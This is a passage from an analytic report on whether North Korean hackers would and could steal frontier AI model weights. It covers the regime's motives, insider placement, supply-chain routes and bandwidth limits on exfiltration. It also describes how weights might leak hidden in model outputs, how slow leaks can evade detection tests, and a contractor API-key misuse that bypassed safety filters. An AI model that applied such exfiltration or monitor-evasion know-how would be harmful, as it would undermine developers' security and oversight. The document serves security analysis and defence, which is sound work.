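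For a thief, model weights have two advantages over cryptocurrency. Nobody can freeze them, and the thief can keep a copy after selling one. But they are harder to sell. Launderers will take stolen coins at some discount on the day of the theft, whereas a thief with a model has to find a customer who wants it, believes it is genuine and will pay before a newer model comes out.

### What the Binance theft changes

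The Binance theft can support opposite conclusions about whether North Korea would try to steal model weights. It could show that the country's best hackers earn far more by stealing cryptocurrency, or it could have made the regime rich enough to pursue thefts that aren't profitable.

The calculation supports the view that stealing weights is a poor use of these people. Including the Binance theft at least doubles the break-even price, even after subtracting all the funds investigators have frozen. But one very large theft is weak evidence that another would succeed, because exchanges have now had a clear warning and American investigators have shown that they can stop nearly half of the money from such a theft.

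Laundering may also limit how much North Korea gains from further thefts. The Bybit thieves took up to seven months to cash out about $1.5 billion. At that pace, the $3.4 billion left from Binance would take about 16 months. Redbord also expects the process to go on for months, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026). If the laundering networks are at capacity, another billion in stolen coins is worth less to Pyongyang than it was in September, and it gives up less by assigning its hackers to other work. This inference fails if the launderers have automated enough of the work to go much faster, and Elliptic found that they were moving money to a new wallet every 25 seconds.

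The scale of the money supports the view that the regime can now afford to steal for other reasons. By Recorded Future's ratios for 2022, the $3.4 billion would equal about 10 percent of the economy or 90 percent of a year's military budget. It would also cover RAND's $1 billion ceiling for an OC5 operation. Owen and També mention a case, reported by the South Korean press in 2022, in which North Korea used cryptocurrency to recruit a South Korean official and gain access to secrets. The same method might work on an employee of an AI company.

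Still, it isn't clear that money was the obstacle. North Korea stole more than $2 billion in 2025 and could have paid for an OC4 operation many times over before it touched Binance. A government also can't buy the staff and access for an OC5 operation in a few months. And a windfall for one unit doesn't necessarily reach the others. Clifford and colleagues found that North Korea's spying units also steal to fund themselves, which would be odd if TraderTraitor's profits flowed freely to them.

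The Bybit theft gives some indication of what the regime does after a windfall. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft in history at the time and brought in more than all of North Korea's thefts in 2024. The regime had the cash by September 2025, yet its hackers stole another $400 million within months and went on to target KelpDAO and Binance. There is no sign that the windfall reduced their interest in money. The regime could also have increased its spending on espionage, which is harder to see.

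The case against TraderTraitor going after model weights is therefore strong, and the option of robbing Binance instead makes it stronger. The case is much weaker for Kimsuky and Andariel. Those units would not rob Binance anyway, and what they steal depends more on what their superiors ask for than on what it would sell for.

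## What North Korea's technology espionage shows about its interests

North Korea's orders to its spying units are secret, and past thefts are an imperfect guide to them. Investigators can usually tell which company the hackers entered, but they often can't tell which files the hackers took, and they nearly always have to infer the purpose of the theft.

### What Andariel looks for

The fullest public list is in FBI and CISA's *North Korea Cyber Group Conducts Global Espionage Campaign* (2024), an advisory on Andariel that American, South Korean and British agencies issued together in July 2024. It covers four main industries:

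- **Defence:** tanks, howitzers, combat ships, submarines, torpedoes and underwater drones.
- **Aerospace:** fighter aircraft, drones, missiles, missile defences, satellites and radar.
- **Nuclear:** uranium processing and enrichment, waste storage, power plants and government research institutes.
- **Engineering:** shipbuilding, robot arms, 3D printing, metal casting and machining.

Medical and energy companies are lesser targets. In all of these industries, Andariel wants working documents such as design drawings, contract specifications and bills of materials, which list a product's parts. The agencies conclude that one of the group's main jobs is to meet the needs of the nuclear and defence programs. Michael Barnhart, then at the security company Mandiant, told Breaking Defense (2024) that "Andariel's the one to go out and find the blueprints" when Kim Jong Un wants something built at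 home.

This attribution is about as strong as public attributions get. Eight agencies from three countries signed it and published technical traces that companies can look for on their own networks. But the advisory lists what Andariel "targeted" without separating what it stole from what it only tried to steal. CSIS's *How Are Cyberattacks Fueling North Korea’s Nuclear Ambitions?* cites Barnhart for the claim that the group did steal plans on uranium enrichment, satellites, submarines and nuclear power plants.

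AI isn't on the list. The closest entries are robot arms, autonomous underwater vehicles and "modeling and simulation services", all of which have obvious military or industrial uses that don't involve a large language model. GPT-4 had been on sale for more than a year by then, so the agencies had good reason to mention AI if they had seen Andariel looking for it.

The list partly reflects what Andariel could reach, though. The group gets in mainly through known flaws in web servers, and it has attacked many organisations at the same time. Once inside, it runs a tool that catalogues the files on each drive by name, size and date. It seems to break in wherever it can and then pick out what is useful. A shipbuilder may be on the list largely because its server was unpatched. Companies that fix known flaws quickly, as the leading AI developers presumably do, would appear less often even if Pyongyang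 were interested in them.

The targets also change. Google traces Andariel back to at least 2009. It finds that the group focused on government agencies and the defence industry from 2017, and that some of its activity in 2019 matched Pyongyang's interest in nuclear issues and energy. An order to collect AI technology would presumably appear as another such shift. Google's findings from February 2026, which The Hacker News (2026) summarised, showed no sign of one and described Andariel attacks on South Korean defence companies, chipmakers and car manufacturers.

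### How ransomware pays for the spying

Andariel funds its espionage by extorting American hospitals and other healthcare organisations. US prosecutors described the scheme in an indictment of an alleged member, Rim Jong Hyok, which they unsealed on the day of the advisory. The hackers locked hospitals' computers, laundered the ransoms and used the proceeds to pay for servers, from which they attacked defence contractors and government agencies. They allegedly took more than 30 gigabytes of data from one American contractor. A fairly small income from ransoms could therefore keep the spying going.

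The FBI and CISA advisory adds that Andariel has sometimes carried out ransomware attacks and espionage on the same day or against the same victim. This makes its motive hard to infer from an attack. An AI company that found North Korean ransomware on its systems could not assume that the hackers wanted only a ransom, since they might have copied research files first. An intrusion that starts as espionage can also end in extortion once the hackers find nothing their superiors would want.

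Clifford and colleagues divide the old Lazarus label into six groups, nearly all of which run money-making operations, as Andariel does. They also describe constant reorganisation, which they consider a deliberate way to keep agencies competing for Kim's favour.

This could make the theft of model weights either more or less likely. A unit that has to cover its own costs has good reason to avoid a year-long operation that may yield nothing. But a unit with its own income may not have to ask for a budget to try something new, and a commander competing for Kim's attention might think a stolen American model would impress him, whether or not anyone could run it. There is no direct evidence that any commander has thought this.

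### A Russian missile designer

North Korean hackers have also spied on friendly countries. In August 2023, Hegel and Milenkoski, in *Comrades in Arms*, reported two compromises at NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a Russian company that designs missiles. They attributed a break-in at the company's email server to ScarCruft, a North Korean espionage group. On the internal network, they found a Lazarus backdoor, a hidden program that lets outsiders back into a system.

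GZERO Media's *North Korea hacked who now?*, citing Reuters, reports that the hackers had access for five months in 2021 and 2022. Outsiders found out because someone in the company's IT department mistakenly uploaded information about the hack to a server that security analysts monitor. The case might otherwise never have become public.

A security company attributed the intrusion to North Korea based on technical evidence. It is much less certain what the hackers took, because the published accounts show that they got into email and internal systems but don't identify a stolen design. They were probably after missile technology. The hacked company makes hypersonic cruise missiles, and according to The Record, the researchers called the intrusion "a highly desirable strategic espionage mission" in support of North Korea's missile program. The case shows that Pyongyang would spy on a friendly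 government's most sensitive supplier to get that technology. There is no public report of a comparable North Korean effort to get AI technology.

### Chipmaking equipment

The break-ins at South Korean chip companies look more relevant to AI at first. In March 2024, South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) said that North Korean hackers had broken into two makers of chipmaking equipment and stolen product design drawings and site photographs. The Asia Business Daily's *NIS* reports that the hackers compromised a configuration management server at one company in December 2023 and a security policy server at the other in February 2024. The Record's *South Korea says semiconductor industry targeted by cyber-spies from North* explains that they mostly used legitimate programs already on the servers, which is harder to detect than using malware.

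This is an official attribution, but it comes from one agency of a government with a direct stake in the conflict, and the agency didn't name the companies. It was also less specific about the purpose of the theft than about the theft itself. Claims Journal's *North Korea Broke Into South Korean Chip Equipment Firms* (2024) quotes the agency's view that the North "might possibly be preparing to produce its own semiconductors" because sanctions made them hard to buy. The agency linked this to rising demand for chips in weapons development.

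A missile's guidance system can use old, fairly simple processors, while the accelerators that run frontier AI models come from the most advanced factories in the world. Drawings from two equipment suppliers would cover a small part of what even a basic chip plant needs. So the thefts suggest that the regime wants to depend less on smuggled electronics, but they provide very little evidence about whether it wants large AI models.

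Andariel's attacks on South Korean chipmakers, reported in the February 2026 findings, suggest that the interest has continued. It is unclear whether the group also carried out the earlier break-ins.

### European drone makers

Drones are the clearest link between what North Korea steals and what it says it wants from AI. ESET's *North Korean Lazarus group targets the drone sector in Europe* (October 2025) described attacks on three defence companies in Central and Southeastern Europe, some of them heavily involved in drones. The hackers almost certainly got in by deceiving employees. The attacks were part of a long-running campaign called Operation DreamJob, in which a target typically receives an attractive job description and a doctored PDF reader to open it. The program installs malware that gives the hackers full control of the computer.

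ESET, a Slovak security company, attributes the attacks to Lazarus with high confidence because the methods and targeted industries match earlier rounds of the campaign. It is less sure of the aim, but suspects that the hackers wanted manufacturing know-how, partly because one of the programs that installed the malware contained a reference to drones. One of the companies helps make at least two drone models that Ukraine uses. It also supplies the industry that builds advanced single-rotor drones, a type that North Korea is developing. ESET doesn't show that the hackers stole any designs.

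North Korea has a record of copying drones. SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Aim at European Drone Companies* describes two North Korean models as copies of the American Global Hawk and Reaper, and mentions reports of Russian help with attack drones. ESET thinks North Korea's drone program has relied heavily on reverse engineering and stolen designs. North Korean soldiers were also fighting for Russia at the time of the hacking, so the hackers may have wanted information about the weapons those soldiers were facing.

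### The cases of 2026

The North Korean espionage that companies have reported in 2026 mostly resembles earlier campaigns. The Hacker News lists Lazarus among the groups targeting aerospace, defence and energy companies, using the same fake job offers and researching targets with AI tools. Kimsuky probably used websites imitating German and American defence organisations to deliver a backdoor.

In October, *North Korean hackers target Ukrainian experts for possible intelligence on Russia's war* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported on a Kimsuky campaign that the South Korean security company Genians had discovered. In one attack, the hackers posed as the organisers of a real cybersecurity conference in Seoul and invited a Ukrainian security expert to speak, with travel expenses paid. The first email contained no malicious link or attachment. Genians thinks Kimsuky may have wanted information on the war,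 on North Korean casualties and on what captured soldiers had told their interrogators. Most of the attacks that Genians saw were unsuccessful.

This Kimsuky campaign shows how closely intelligence collection can follow events, although its target wasn't technology. Ukraine transferred two North Korean prisoners to South Korea in September, and Genians suggests that Pyongyang would want to know what they might disclose. Kimsuky already knows how to approach researchers with conference invitations, and it could use the same method to collect on AI if AI became as urgent to the leadership as those prisoners.

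### Does the regime steal only what it can use?

These cases suggest that North Korea steals technology when a program at home is ready to use it. The table applies this rule to the main cases and to model weights. The last column is an estimate.

| What the hackers took or sought | Who in North Korea could use it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Missile and satellite designs | A program that has launched more than 100 missiles since 2022 | Almost at once |
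| Information on uranium enrichment | A nuclear program with an estimated 50 warheads in January 2024 | Almost at once |
| Drone designs and manufacturing know-how | Drone makers that the regime is investing in heavily | Within a few years |
| Drawings of chipmaking equipment | A chip industry that the regime may only be planning | Many years, if ever |
| Information on the war in Ukraine | The army and the foreign ministry | At once, though it dates quickly |
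| Frontier model weights | Hacking units and military researchers | Soon, if they have enough accelerators |

The rule mostly holds, but it is too easy to satisfy. North Korea builds almost every kind of conventional weapon as well as nuclear ones, so nearly any stolen defence document will match some program. Analysts also tend to work backwards from the company the hackers entered, looking for a North Korean project that resembles its products and naming that project as the motive. The rule would be more convincing if someone had found North Korean hackers ignoring valuable technology that the country couldn't use, but companies rarely know what an intruder saw and didn't take.

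Chips are the best counterexample because, if the NIS is right, the regime collected designs for an industry it had hardly begun to build, expecting sanctions to keep causing shortages. It could reason the same way about AI and steal a model now in case foreign companies restrict access later. However, machine drawings stay useful for decades, while a stolen model may fall behind freely downloadable ones before the country finds the hardware to run it.

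Weights are also a finished product, while most items on Andariel's list are blueprints that an existing factory could use. If North Korea's spies treat AI as they have treated missiles and drones, they may look first for smaller systems, such as software that helps drones recognise targets. They would find those at defence companies they already attack, so they wouldn't need to break into OpenAI or Anthropic.

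### What Kim Jong Un wants from AI

Kim's public remarks on AI are largely about drones. In March 2025 the state news agency KCNA reported that he had watched tests of reconnaissance drones and of attack drones that use AI. It said he wanted unmanned equipment and AI to have top priority in modernising the armed forces. That September, KCNA reported that he again called for rapid work on AI at another drone test.

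A frontier language model would contribute little to this directly. An attack drone has to recognise a vehicle or follow terrain with a small chip and a limited battery, so it needs a compact model trained on images rather than one that fills 25 accelerators. Engineers on the ground could use a large model to write control software or label training images, but an open-weight model can already do much of that. Facial recognition for surveillance also takes specialised models that are far smaller than a frontier one. A large language model would be more useful to security police sorting through intercepted messages, though an open-weight one might be good enough.

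These statements are propaganda as well as policy. KCNA publishes them partly to make the army look modern, and Kim would be unlikely to announce that he wanted to steal an American model. The hackers' behaviour is probably better evidence, and it shows much more interest in language models than his speeches do.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says* (August 2026) described the setup that Genians had found at Kimsuky. The group had installed Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, which are programs for running models on one's own computers. It had also set up retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and passes the relevant parts to a model so that it can answer questions about them. Genians thought the tools could help Kimsuky automate attacks, write better phishing emails and analyse stolen material.

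This finding may be the best public evidence that a North Korean unit would value model weights. An espionage group with thousands of stolen emails would want to search them with a model without uploading them to an American company, so a better model that it could run privately would be useful. But hobbyists use the same programs to run free models, and the finding doesn't show that Kimsuky found those models inadequate or wanted to steal a better one.

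Other units seem content with hosted access. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that Andariel sent thousands of repetitive prompts to a model to analyse known software flaws and check whether code for exploiting them worked. Google thinks this gave the group a larger set of working attacks than it could practically manage without AI. The volume suggests that the service's monitoring, if any, didn't stop Andariel quickly, so the group may have felt little need for a private copy of the model. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) finds that North Korean groups are expanding their use of AI, but to varying degrees.

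### AI companies and researchers as targets

None of the cases above involves North Korean hackers stealing model weights or unpublished AI research. A few reports could be mistaken for evidence of such theft.

*North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, November 2026) describes attacks by a suspected North Korean group that Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. The hackers spread malware by abusing their victims' AI coding assistants. The victims were cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe, so the hackers were probably after money rather than AI technology. Google's May report also describes attacks on AI software, but it attributes them to a group called TeamPCP, and the intruders tried to move from the software into wider networks for ransomware and extortion. The TeamPCP attacks are a good reason to protect AI software, but they are not evidence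 about Pyongyang's interests.

Wages cause a similar problem. *North Korea accounts for almost half of all attacks against tech industry* (Collins, 2026) describes IT workers, who want well-paid remote jobs, and AI companies offer many of these. An AI developer that read only the headline might conclude that North Korea was after its research. Wages explain the applicant 38 North described, who got an interview with an AI-focused organisation, at least as well as espionage does.

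But a worker who took the job for the salary can still steal research, and Clifford and colleagues saw some of these workers searching internal documents. If a worker copied training code unrelated to his job, or repeatedly asked for access to stored model weights, that would be much better evidence of an interest in AI than his employment alone. A phishing campaign that asked researchers for unpublished results would also count, if investigators could connect it to one of the North Korean groups.

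The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that North Korea hasn't tried. The intrusion at NPO Mashinostroyeniya lasted for months and became public by accident. An AI company might miss a similar intrusion, or find it and keep quiet. The advisory on Andariel came out eight months before Kim called for AI to have top priority, so it could not cover any later attempts, and investigators often publish a case long after the hackers first get in.

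Google is better placed than most to notice if North Korea starts trying to steal AI models, because it develops frontier models and also tracks North Korean hackers. In 2026 it published several findings on how those hackers use AI. None describes an attempt to steal a model, though Google would have commercial reasons to say little about an attack on its own models. For now, the evidence that North Korean spies want to use AI is much stronger than the evidence that they want to steal it. A single order from Kim could make model theft a goal, and judging by how slowly the other cases came to light, outsiders might not learn of it for a year or more.

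## Whether North Korea could get the weights out of an AI company

If Kim ordered the theft, his hackers would have to get into a leading AI company, reach the servers that hold the weights and copy out a very large file before anyone stopped them. They have a long record of getting into companies, but much less experience of moving terabytes out of one that is watching for such transfers.

### Where North Korea falls on RAND's scale

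North Korea could probably mount an operation at the lower end of OC4, the class for the standard operations of leading state hackers. This is an inference from its public record, which matches some parts of that class better than others.

North Korea has enough money and staff to attempt the theft. Its alleged cyber budget, which RAND puts at $400 million to $800 million a year, would pay for dozens of OC4 operations. Each would need about 100 people, just over one percent of the 8,400 cyber staff that South Korean intelligence counts. North Korean hackers are patient, and they spent months targeting a single administrator before the Bybit theft.

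OC5 looks out of reach for North Korea. One operation of that class would occupy about an eighth of its whole force. RAND reports that the US Defense Department set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020 and another $2.6 billion for training, and that the FBI's director implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. North Korea's alleged budget is at most roughly a fifth of the US figure for operations, and its force is about a twentieth the size of China's. The budget figure could be badly wrong, but it would have to be several times too low to close the gap with the US.

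Skills are harder to compare than budgets. RAND sorts its 38 attack vectors into nine categories, and there is much more public evidence of North Korea using some categories than others.

| Category of attack | North Korea's public record |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Extensive. Andariel uses known flaws in web servers, and fake job tests install malware. Some groups have used zero-days. |
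| Compromising credentials | Extensive, mostly by deceiving employees. |
| Undermining the access control system itself | No clear case. The Binance thieves reached the systems that approve withdrawals, but apparently through an engineer's laptop. |
| Bypassing the main security system, for example by finding a badly protected copy | Little on record, though Andariel catalogues the drives it reaches and might well find such a copy. |
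| AI-specific attacks | A suspected North Korean group has abused AI coding assistants to attack cryptocurrency organisations. No known theft or distillation of a model. |
| Isolated networks, wiretaps and side channels (data that leaks through, say, a chip's power use) | No known case in the United States. |
| Physical access | No known break-in at an American company. |
| Supply chain | Demonstrated at Bybit, through the company that supplied its wallet software. |
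| Human intelligence | Extensive in placing job candidates. One reported case of paying an official for secrets, in South Korea. |

North Korea's record is strongest in attacks that rely on deceiving someone remotely and weakest in those that need people on site. This matters because RAND's description of OC4 includes specialists in physical operations and the ability to intercept communications. North Korea has no embassy in Washington, only a mission to the United Nations in New York, so it has few places in the country to base either kind of work. US prosecutors have convicted Americans who helped North Koreans abroad appear to be working in the United States by keeping employers' laptops at home, but this help falls far short of entering a data centre.

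RAND defines each class to include all the abilities of those below it. North Korea doesn't fit this well, because it seems to be at OC4 in deceiving people and breaking in remotely, but perhaps at OC3 in physical operations in the United States. In such cases, RAND advises picking the class that fits best and adjusting for the differences. An AI company planning for North Korea would therefore start from OC4 and worry more about fraudulent job applicants than about physical break-ins.

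This placement could be too low. RAND points out that capable attackers can anonymously hire local criminals to get at a device or a building, at almost no risk to themselves. North Korea has already used unwitting outsiders in an assassination. The two women who killed Kim's half-brother with a nerve agent at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017 said they thought it was a television prank. Advanced hacking groups also usually operate for years before anyone discovers them, so a blank in the table may only mean that nobody has noticed that kind of attack. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible attacks are in four of the nine categories (physical access, wiretaps and the like, suppliers, and human intelligence), including those where North Korea's record is thinnest.

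Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of ability. Anthropic (2026) found in its September threat report that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. RAND set its classes in 2024. If a team of 30 can now do work that took 100 people then, more of North Korea's units could run an OC4 operation than the table suggests. Defenders have AI tools too, but they have to protect every route to the weights because an attacker needs only one.

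North Korea could arguably also be placed lower, because most of its operations are well below OC4. An attack on an AI company would reach that class only if the regime moved some of its best people off work that already makes money.

### Getting in through hiring and suppliers

Intelligence services have long trained people to apply for jobs at the organisations they want to spy on. RAND considers this more costly than bribing an existing employee but more reliable. It adds that the spies don't need separate training for each target, because companies tend to select candidates on similar criteria. A state that often plants spies this way can use people it trained long before it chose the company.

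Thousands of North Korean workers practise passing technical interviews under false names to earn wages, and Recorded Future has documented front companies in China that imitate real IT firms to support them. Wages from the companies that hire these workers have largely covered the cost that normally limits placing insiders. If the regime wanted someone inside an AI company, it would already have plenty of candidates with a false history and experience of remote work.

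However, a job at an AI company doesn't bring access to the weights. A company that met RAND's SL3 benchmark would let no more than 20 people copy them. Another 50 or so could work with them directly on an isolated network, and about 100 could use them through software that limits how much data comes out. The company would check everyone's background, rescreen people with sensitive access every six months and require two people to approve any change to sensitive code. An impostor hired as a remote web developer would not be among the 20 people who could copy the weights, but he could still read internal documents, learn who those people are and help outside hackers deceive one of them.

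The hackers could also approach one of those people directly. RAND stresses that a spy who recruits an employee doesn't have to admit whom he works for, and can choose a story to suit the employee's beliefs. An employee who would never knowingly help Pyongyang might help a supposed campaigner for openness if he thinks his company is too secretive. TraderTraitor's operators already pose as recruiters and business contacts, so they wouldn't have to learn much. This may be North Korea's best route to the weights, because it uses the regime's strongest skill on the few people whose access matters.

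North Korea could also get into an AI company through its suppliers. Outside code often makes up most of a modern company's software, according to RAND, and each supplier's weaknesses become the company's own. In March 2026 TeamPCP, a hacking group whose attacks on AI software Google has described, tampered with LiteLLM, a package that many AI applications use to connect to models. Recorded Future says the package had 95 million downloads a month and that the hackers reached it by compromising Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. TeamPCP has no known tie to North Korea, but the North Korean hackers who robbed Bybit would probably be interested in a supplier used across the AI industry.

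Recorded Future recommends in-person interviews to catch fake applicants and tighter limits on each vendor's access. These measures would cost an AI company far less than redesigning its data centres, and they address the methods North Korea uses most.

### Moving a very large file

A cryptocurrency thief needs to control a signing or withdrawal process only briefly. Once the victim's systems have approved a transfer, the blockchain carries it out, and the thief no longer has to stay hidden. The main part of the Binance theft took about 15 minutes, and the instructions that moved the money were no longer than a short email.

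Someone stealing weights has to stay unnoticed until the whole file has left the company's network. If the company cuts the connection halfway, the thief has half a model, which is close to useless because the model uses every layer to produce each word. A trillion-weight model of 2 terabytes would take about 44 hours to send at 100 megabits per second, an ordinary speed for a home connection.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to send 2 terabytes |
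|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |
| 25 kilobits per second | 20 years |

At the higher speeds, a thief could finish over a weekend, and a company that didn't monitor its traffic might not notice until afterward. At 1 megabit per second, the hackers would have to stay inside for six months, longer than the five months they are known to have spent inside the missile designer NPO Mashinostroyeniya. If open-weight models trail the frontier by only about six months, free models might match the stolen one by the time the copying finished.

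The times would be shorter for a smaller model, or for a thief willing to accept a lower-quality copy, and longer for the largest models. They apply only if the connection is steady and nobody interrupts it.

North Korean hackers have moved data on nearly this scale at least once. South Korean police said in 2024 that Lazarus had taken about 1,014 gigabytes from the country's court computer network between early 2021 and early 2023. This is probably the best public evidence that North Korea could get a file as large as a model out of a network without being stopped. But the theft took about two years, at an average of about 0.12 megabits per second. At that rate, 2 terabytes would take just over four years. The courts also presumably watched their traffic less closely than an AI company would.

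#### Why developers limit outbound traffic

The large size of the weights file makes its theft easier to detect. When Anthropic announced new protections in 2025, it said it limits the rate at which data leaves its systems for this reason. An unusually large flow can trigger an alarm and be blocked. The company hopes eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had taken over much of its network would struggle to finish copying the weights before it noticed. It also found that setting the limits forced it to work out where its data normally goes, which made other intrusions easier to spot.

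RAND's SL4 benchmark would go much further. It suggests hardware that limits the data leaving over all connections combined to about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. In the last row of the table, that is 25 kilobits per second, slower than an old dial-up modem. At roughly four bytes per token, a whole protected site could send out only about 800 tokens of text a second, far less than a popular chatbot produces. This is why the experts RAND interviewed argued so heatedly about the measure. Some thought such limits were extremely useful and barely got in the way, while others thought they would cripple legitimate use and wouldn't work anyway.

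A company that sells access to a model can't stop all outgoing data, because customers have to receive answers. A thief who controlled the servers could in principle hide pieces of the weights in those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes verifying the model's output to catch this. It also recommends other precautions, such as letting servers send messages only in reply to requests.

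*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) develops the idea into a test that a company can check after every answer while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a level it chooses. In trials on four models, the test quickly caught altered output from an attacker who didn't know the random seed, the number that fixes the model's otherwise random choice of words. Some attackers who knew the seed and leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 answers.

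A leak that slow hardly matters for weights. At three hundredths of a bit per token, leaking 2 terabytes would take about 530 trillion tokens, or nearly a year and a half of output from a service that produced a trillion tokens a day. But leaking a 256-bit key, the kind that controls a bitcoin wallet, would take fewer than 9,000 tokens, or a few dozen answers of ordinary length. Unlike model weights, the secrets North Korean thieves are used to stealing are small enough to get through almost any limit on traffic.

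Research secrets are small too. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the NSA warned on 2 December of undisclosed discoveries by AI companies that threaten current encryption. A description of one might fill only a few pages, so bandwidth limits would not prevent its theft. North Korea funds itself partly by stealing cryptocurrency, so it could have more use for these discoveries than for the weights, depending on which systems they affect. There is no public sign that its hackers have looked for them.

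Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out by hand, since a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. Strict limits therefore push thieves towards physical access and insiders, and North Korea has no known record of physical operations in the United States. Developers also have to move weights between their own data centres on fast links, so the limits help only if they cover every network route out.

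### How well the companies are protected

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* (Georgakopoulos, 2026) attributes this information to two people who knew the results. By RAND's definitions, this rating means the companies can cope with most criminal hackers but remain exposed to a serious state operation.

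Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need against a state as capable as China. In Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, she says they haven't gone further because they would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees near sensitive information, all of which could slow their research. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments with them. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

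Anthropic disputed how the report described the assessments. It said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems, according to Faisal. Neither company immediately answered Reuters, which could not verify the story. The objection is fair, because an outsider can't see every defence and could rate a company too low, though an outsider could also miss weaknesses.

However, Anthropic's own documents support the general finding. Faisal reports that Anthropic called the security around its more capable models insufficient in its August 2026 risk report. In the report, Anthropic treats sophisticated insiders and states that use new chains of zero-days as out of scope for its present safeguards. It said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop these attackers, and that it was investing heavily so that it could.

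North Korea's best methods fall close to that boundary. A worker the regime placed in the company and supported from outside would probably count as a sophisticated insider. A deceived engineer is harder to classify, because he is neither malicious nor sophisticated but the people deceiving him are both. North Korea's hackers need new zero-days less than most states' hackers would, because they can so often persuade someone to let them in.

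A rating of just under SL3 gives only a rough idea of how an attack would go. A company has to meet every requirement of a level to reach it, so it could miss SL3 over something that hardly matters against North Korea, such as how often guards sweep the building for hidden devices. It could also exceed its rating in some areas. For example, Anthropic's limits on outgoing data resemble a measure that RAND doesn't require until SL4, though RAND wants hardware to enforce it. Some of the experts who helped design the scale thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

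Taken at face value, though, the scale puts the companies about one level below what they would need against the best operation North Korea could mount. They don't need the defences that would stop the most capable states. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes those defences as purpose-built sites with one-way data links and software that operators can't freely change.

We assumed earlier that an attempt on a model is one-fifth as likely to succeed as an attempt on an exchange. If getting in and reaching the right servers is equally hard in both cases, this means the thieves would get the file out unnoticed one time in five. That may be too low for a company with fast, poorly monitored connections. For a company that limits outgoing traffic to around 1 megabit per second and investigates anything unusual, one in twenty seems closer, which would put the break-even price at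 about $1.4 billion. One in five and one in twenty are both guesses, but they show how much the answer depends on how the company limits and monitors outgoing traffic.

### The Mythos incident

In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos through a contractor on the day Anthropic announced the model. According to Recorded Future, they guessed its online address from the names of earlier models.

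The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises Anthropic's later account of what is probably the same incident. A few contractors at data-labelling companies, which prepare material for training, exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. They then used models unrelated to their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos was available through it for about two of them, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day.

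Anthropic says that nobody took model weights or customer data, or broke into its core networks. The contractors had only hosted access and could not have obtained the weights through any number of requests, so they could no longer run the model once Anthropic cut off that access. If they had held the weights, the tip would have come too late to stop them from running it.

People at an outside vendor could use one of Anthropic's most capable models for two weeks before Anthropic found out, and it found out because somebody told it. That delay is alarming for a company worried about North Korea, whose hackers would look for the same kind of weak point and be less likely to talk about it. But getting from a labelling vendor's login to the storage that holds the weights would take a second, much harder intrusion, and nothing in either account suggests that anyone attempted it.

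The incident also supports the view that North Korea might settle for stolen access to models instead of stealing the weights. Its hackers would eventually lose each key and have to find another, but they already steal credentials routinely.

### Whether it has already happened

There is no public case of North Korea stealing a frontier model's weights, and no government or company has publicly described a North Korean attempt. RAND counts the leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models as the irreversible leaks so far, and they have no reported connection to North Korea.

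Known breaches of AI companies have exposed information other than model weights. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) describes an intrusion into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. The intruder took details of how the company designed its technology, but apparently no algorithms or training data. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not disclose the breach publicly, and the press reported it in 2024.

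## Whether North Korea could run a stolen model, and what it would gain

If North Korea stole a model's complete weights, it would still need hardware to run them. The hardware for one model is a small purchase by the AI industry's standards, and affordable for a regime that has recently stolen large sums of cryptocurrency. But it is far better than anything researchers have found in North Korea, so the regime would have to smuggle it in, rent it or keep it abroad.

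### How much hardware a stolen model needs

Developers don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so this calculation uses an illustrative model with 2 trillion weights (also called parameters). Stored at one byte each, the weights fill 2 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 1.13 terabytes. Two servers have 2.26 terabytes, so the model would fit with about 256 gigabytes to spare.

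That leaves little memory for running the model. As a model works, the system stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This takes about 70 kilobytes per token in DeepSeek-V3 and about 500 in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, two open-weight models whose designs are public. Hackers would mostly want to run agents, sessions in which the model uses software tools to work through a long task on its own. An agent that had processed 100,000 tokens of code and notes would take up 7 gigabytes with DeepSeek's design and 50 with Llama's. If the serving software needs another 50 gigabytes or so, two servers could run about 28 agents at once with DeepSeek's design, but only 4 with Llama's.

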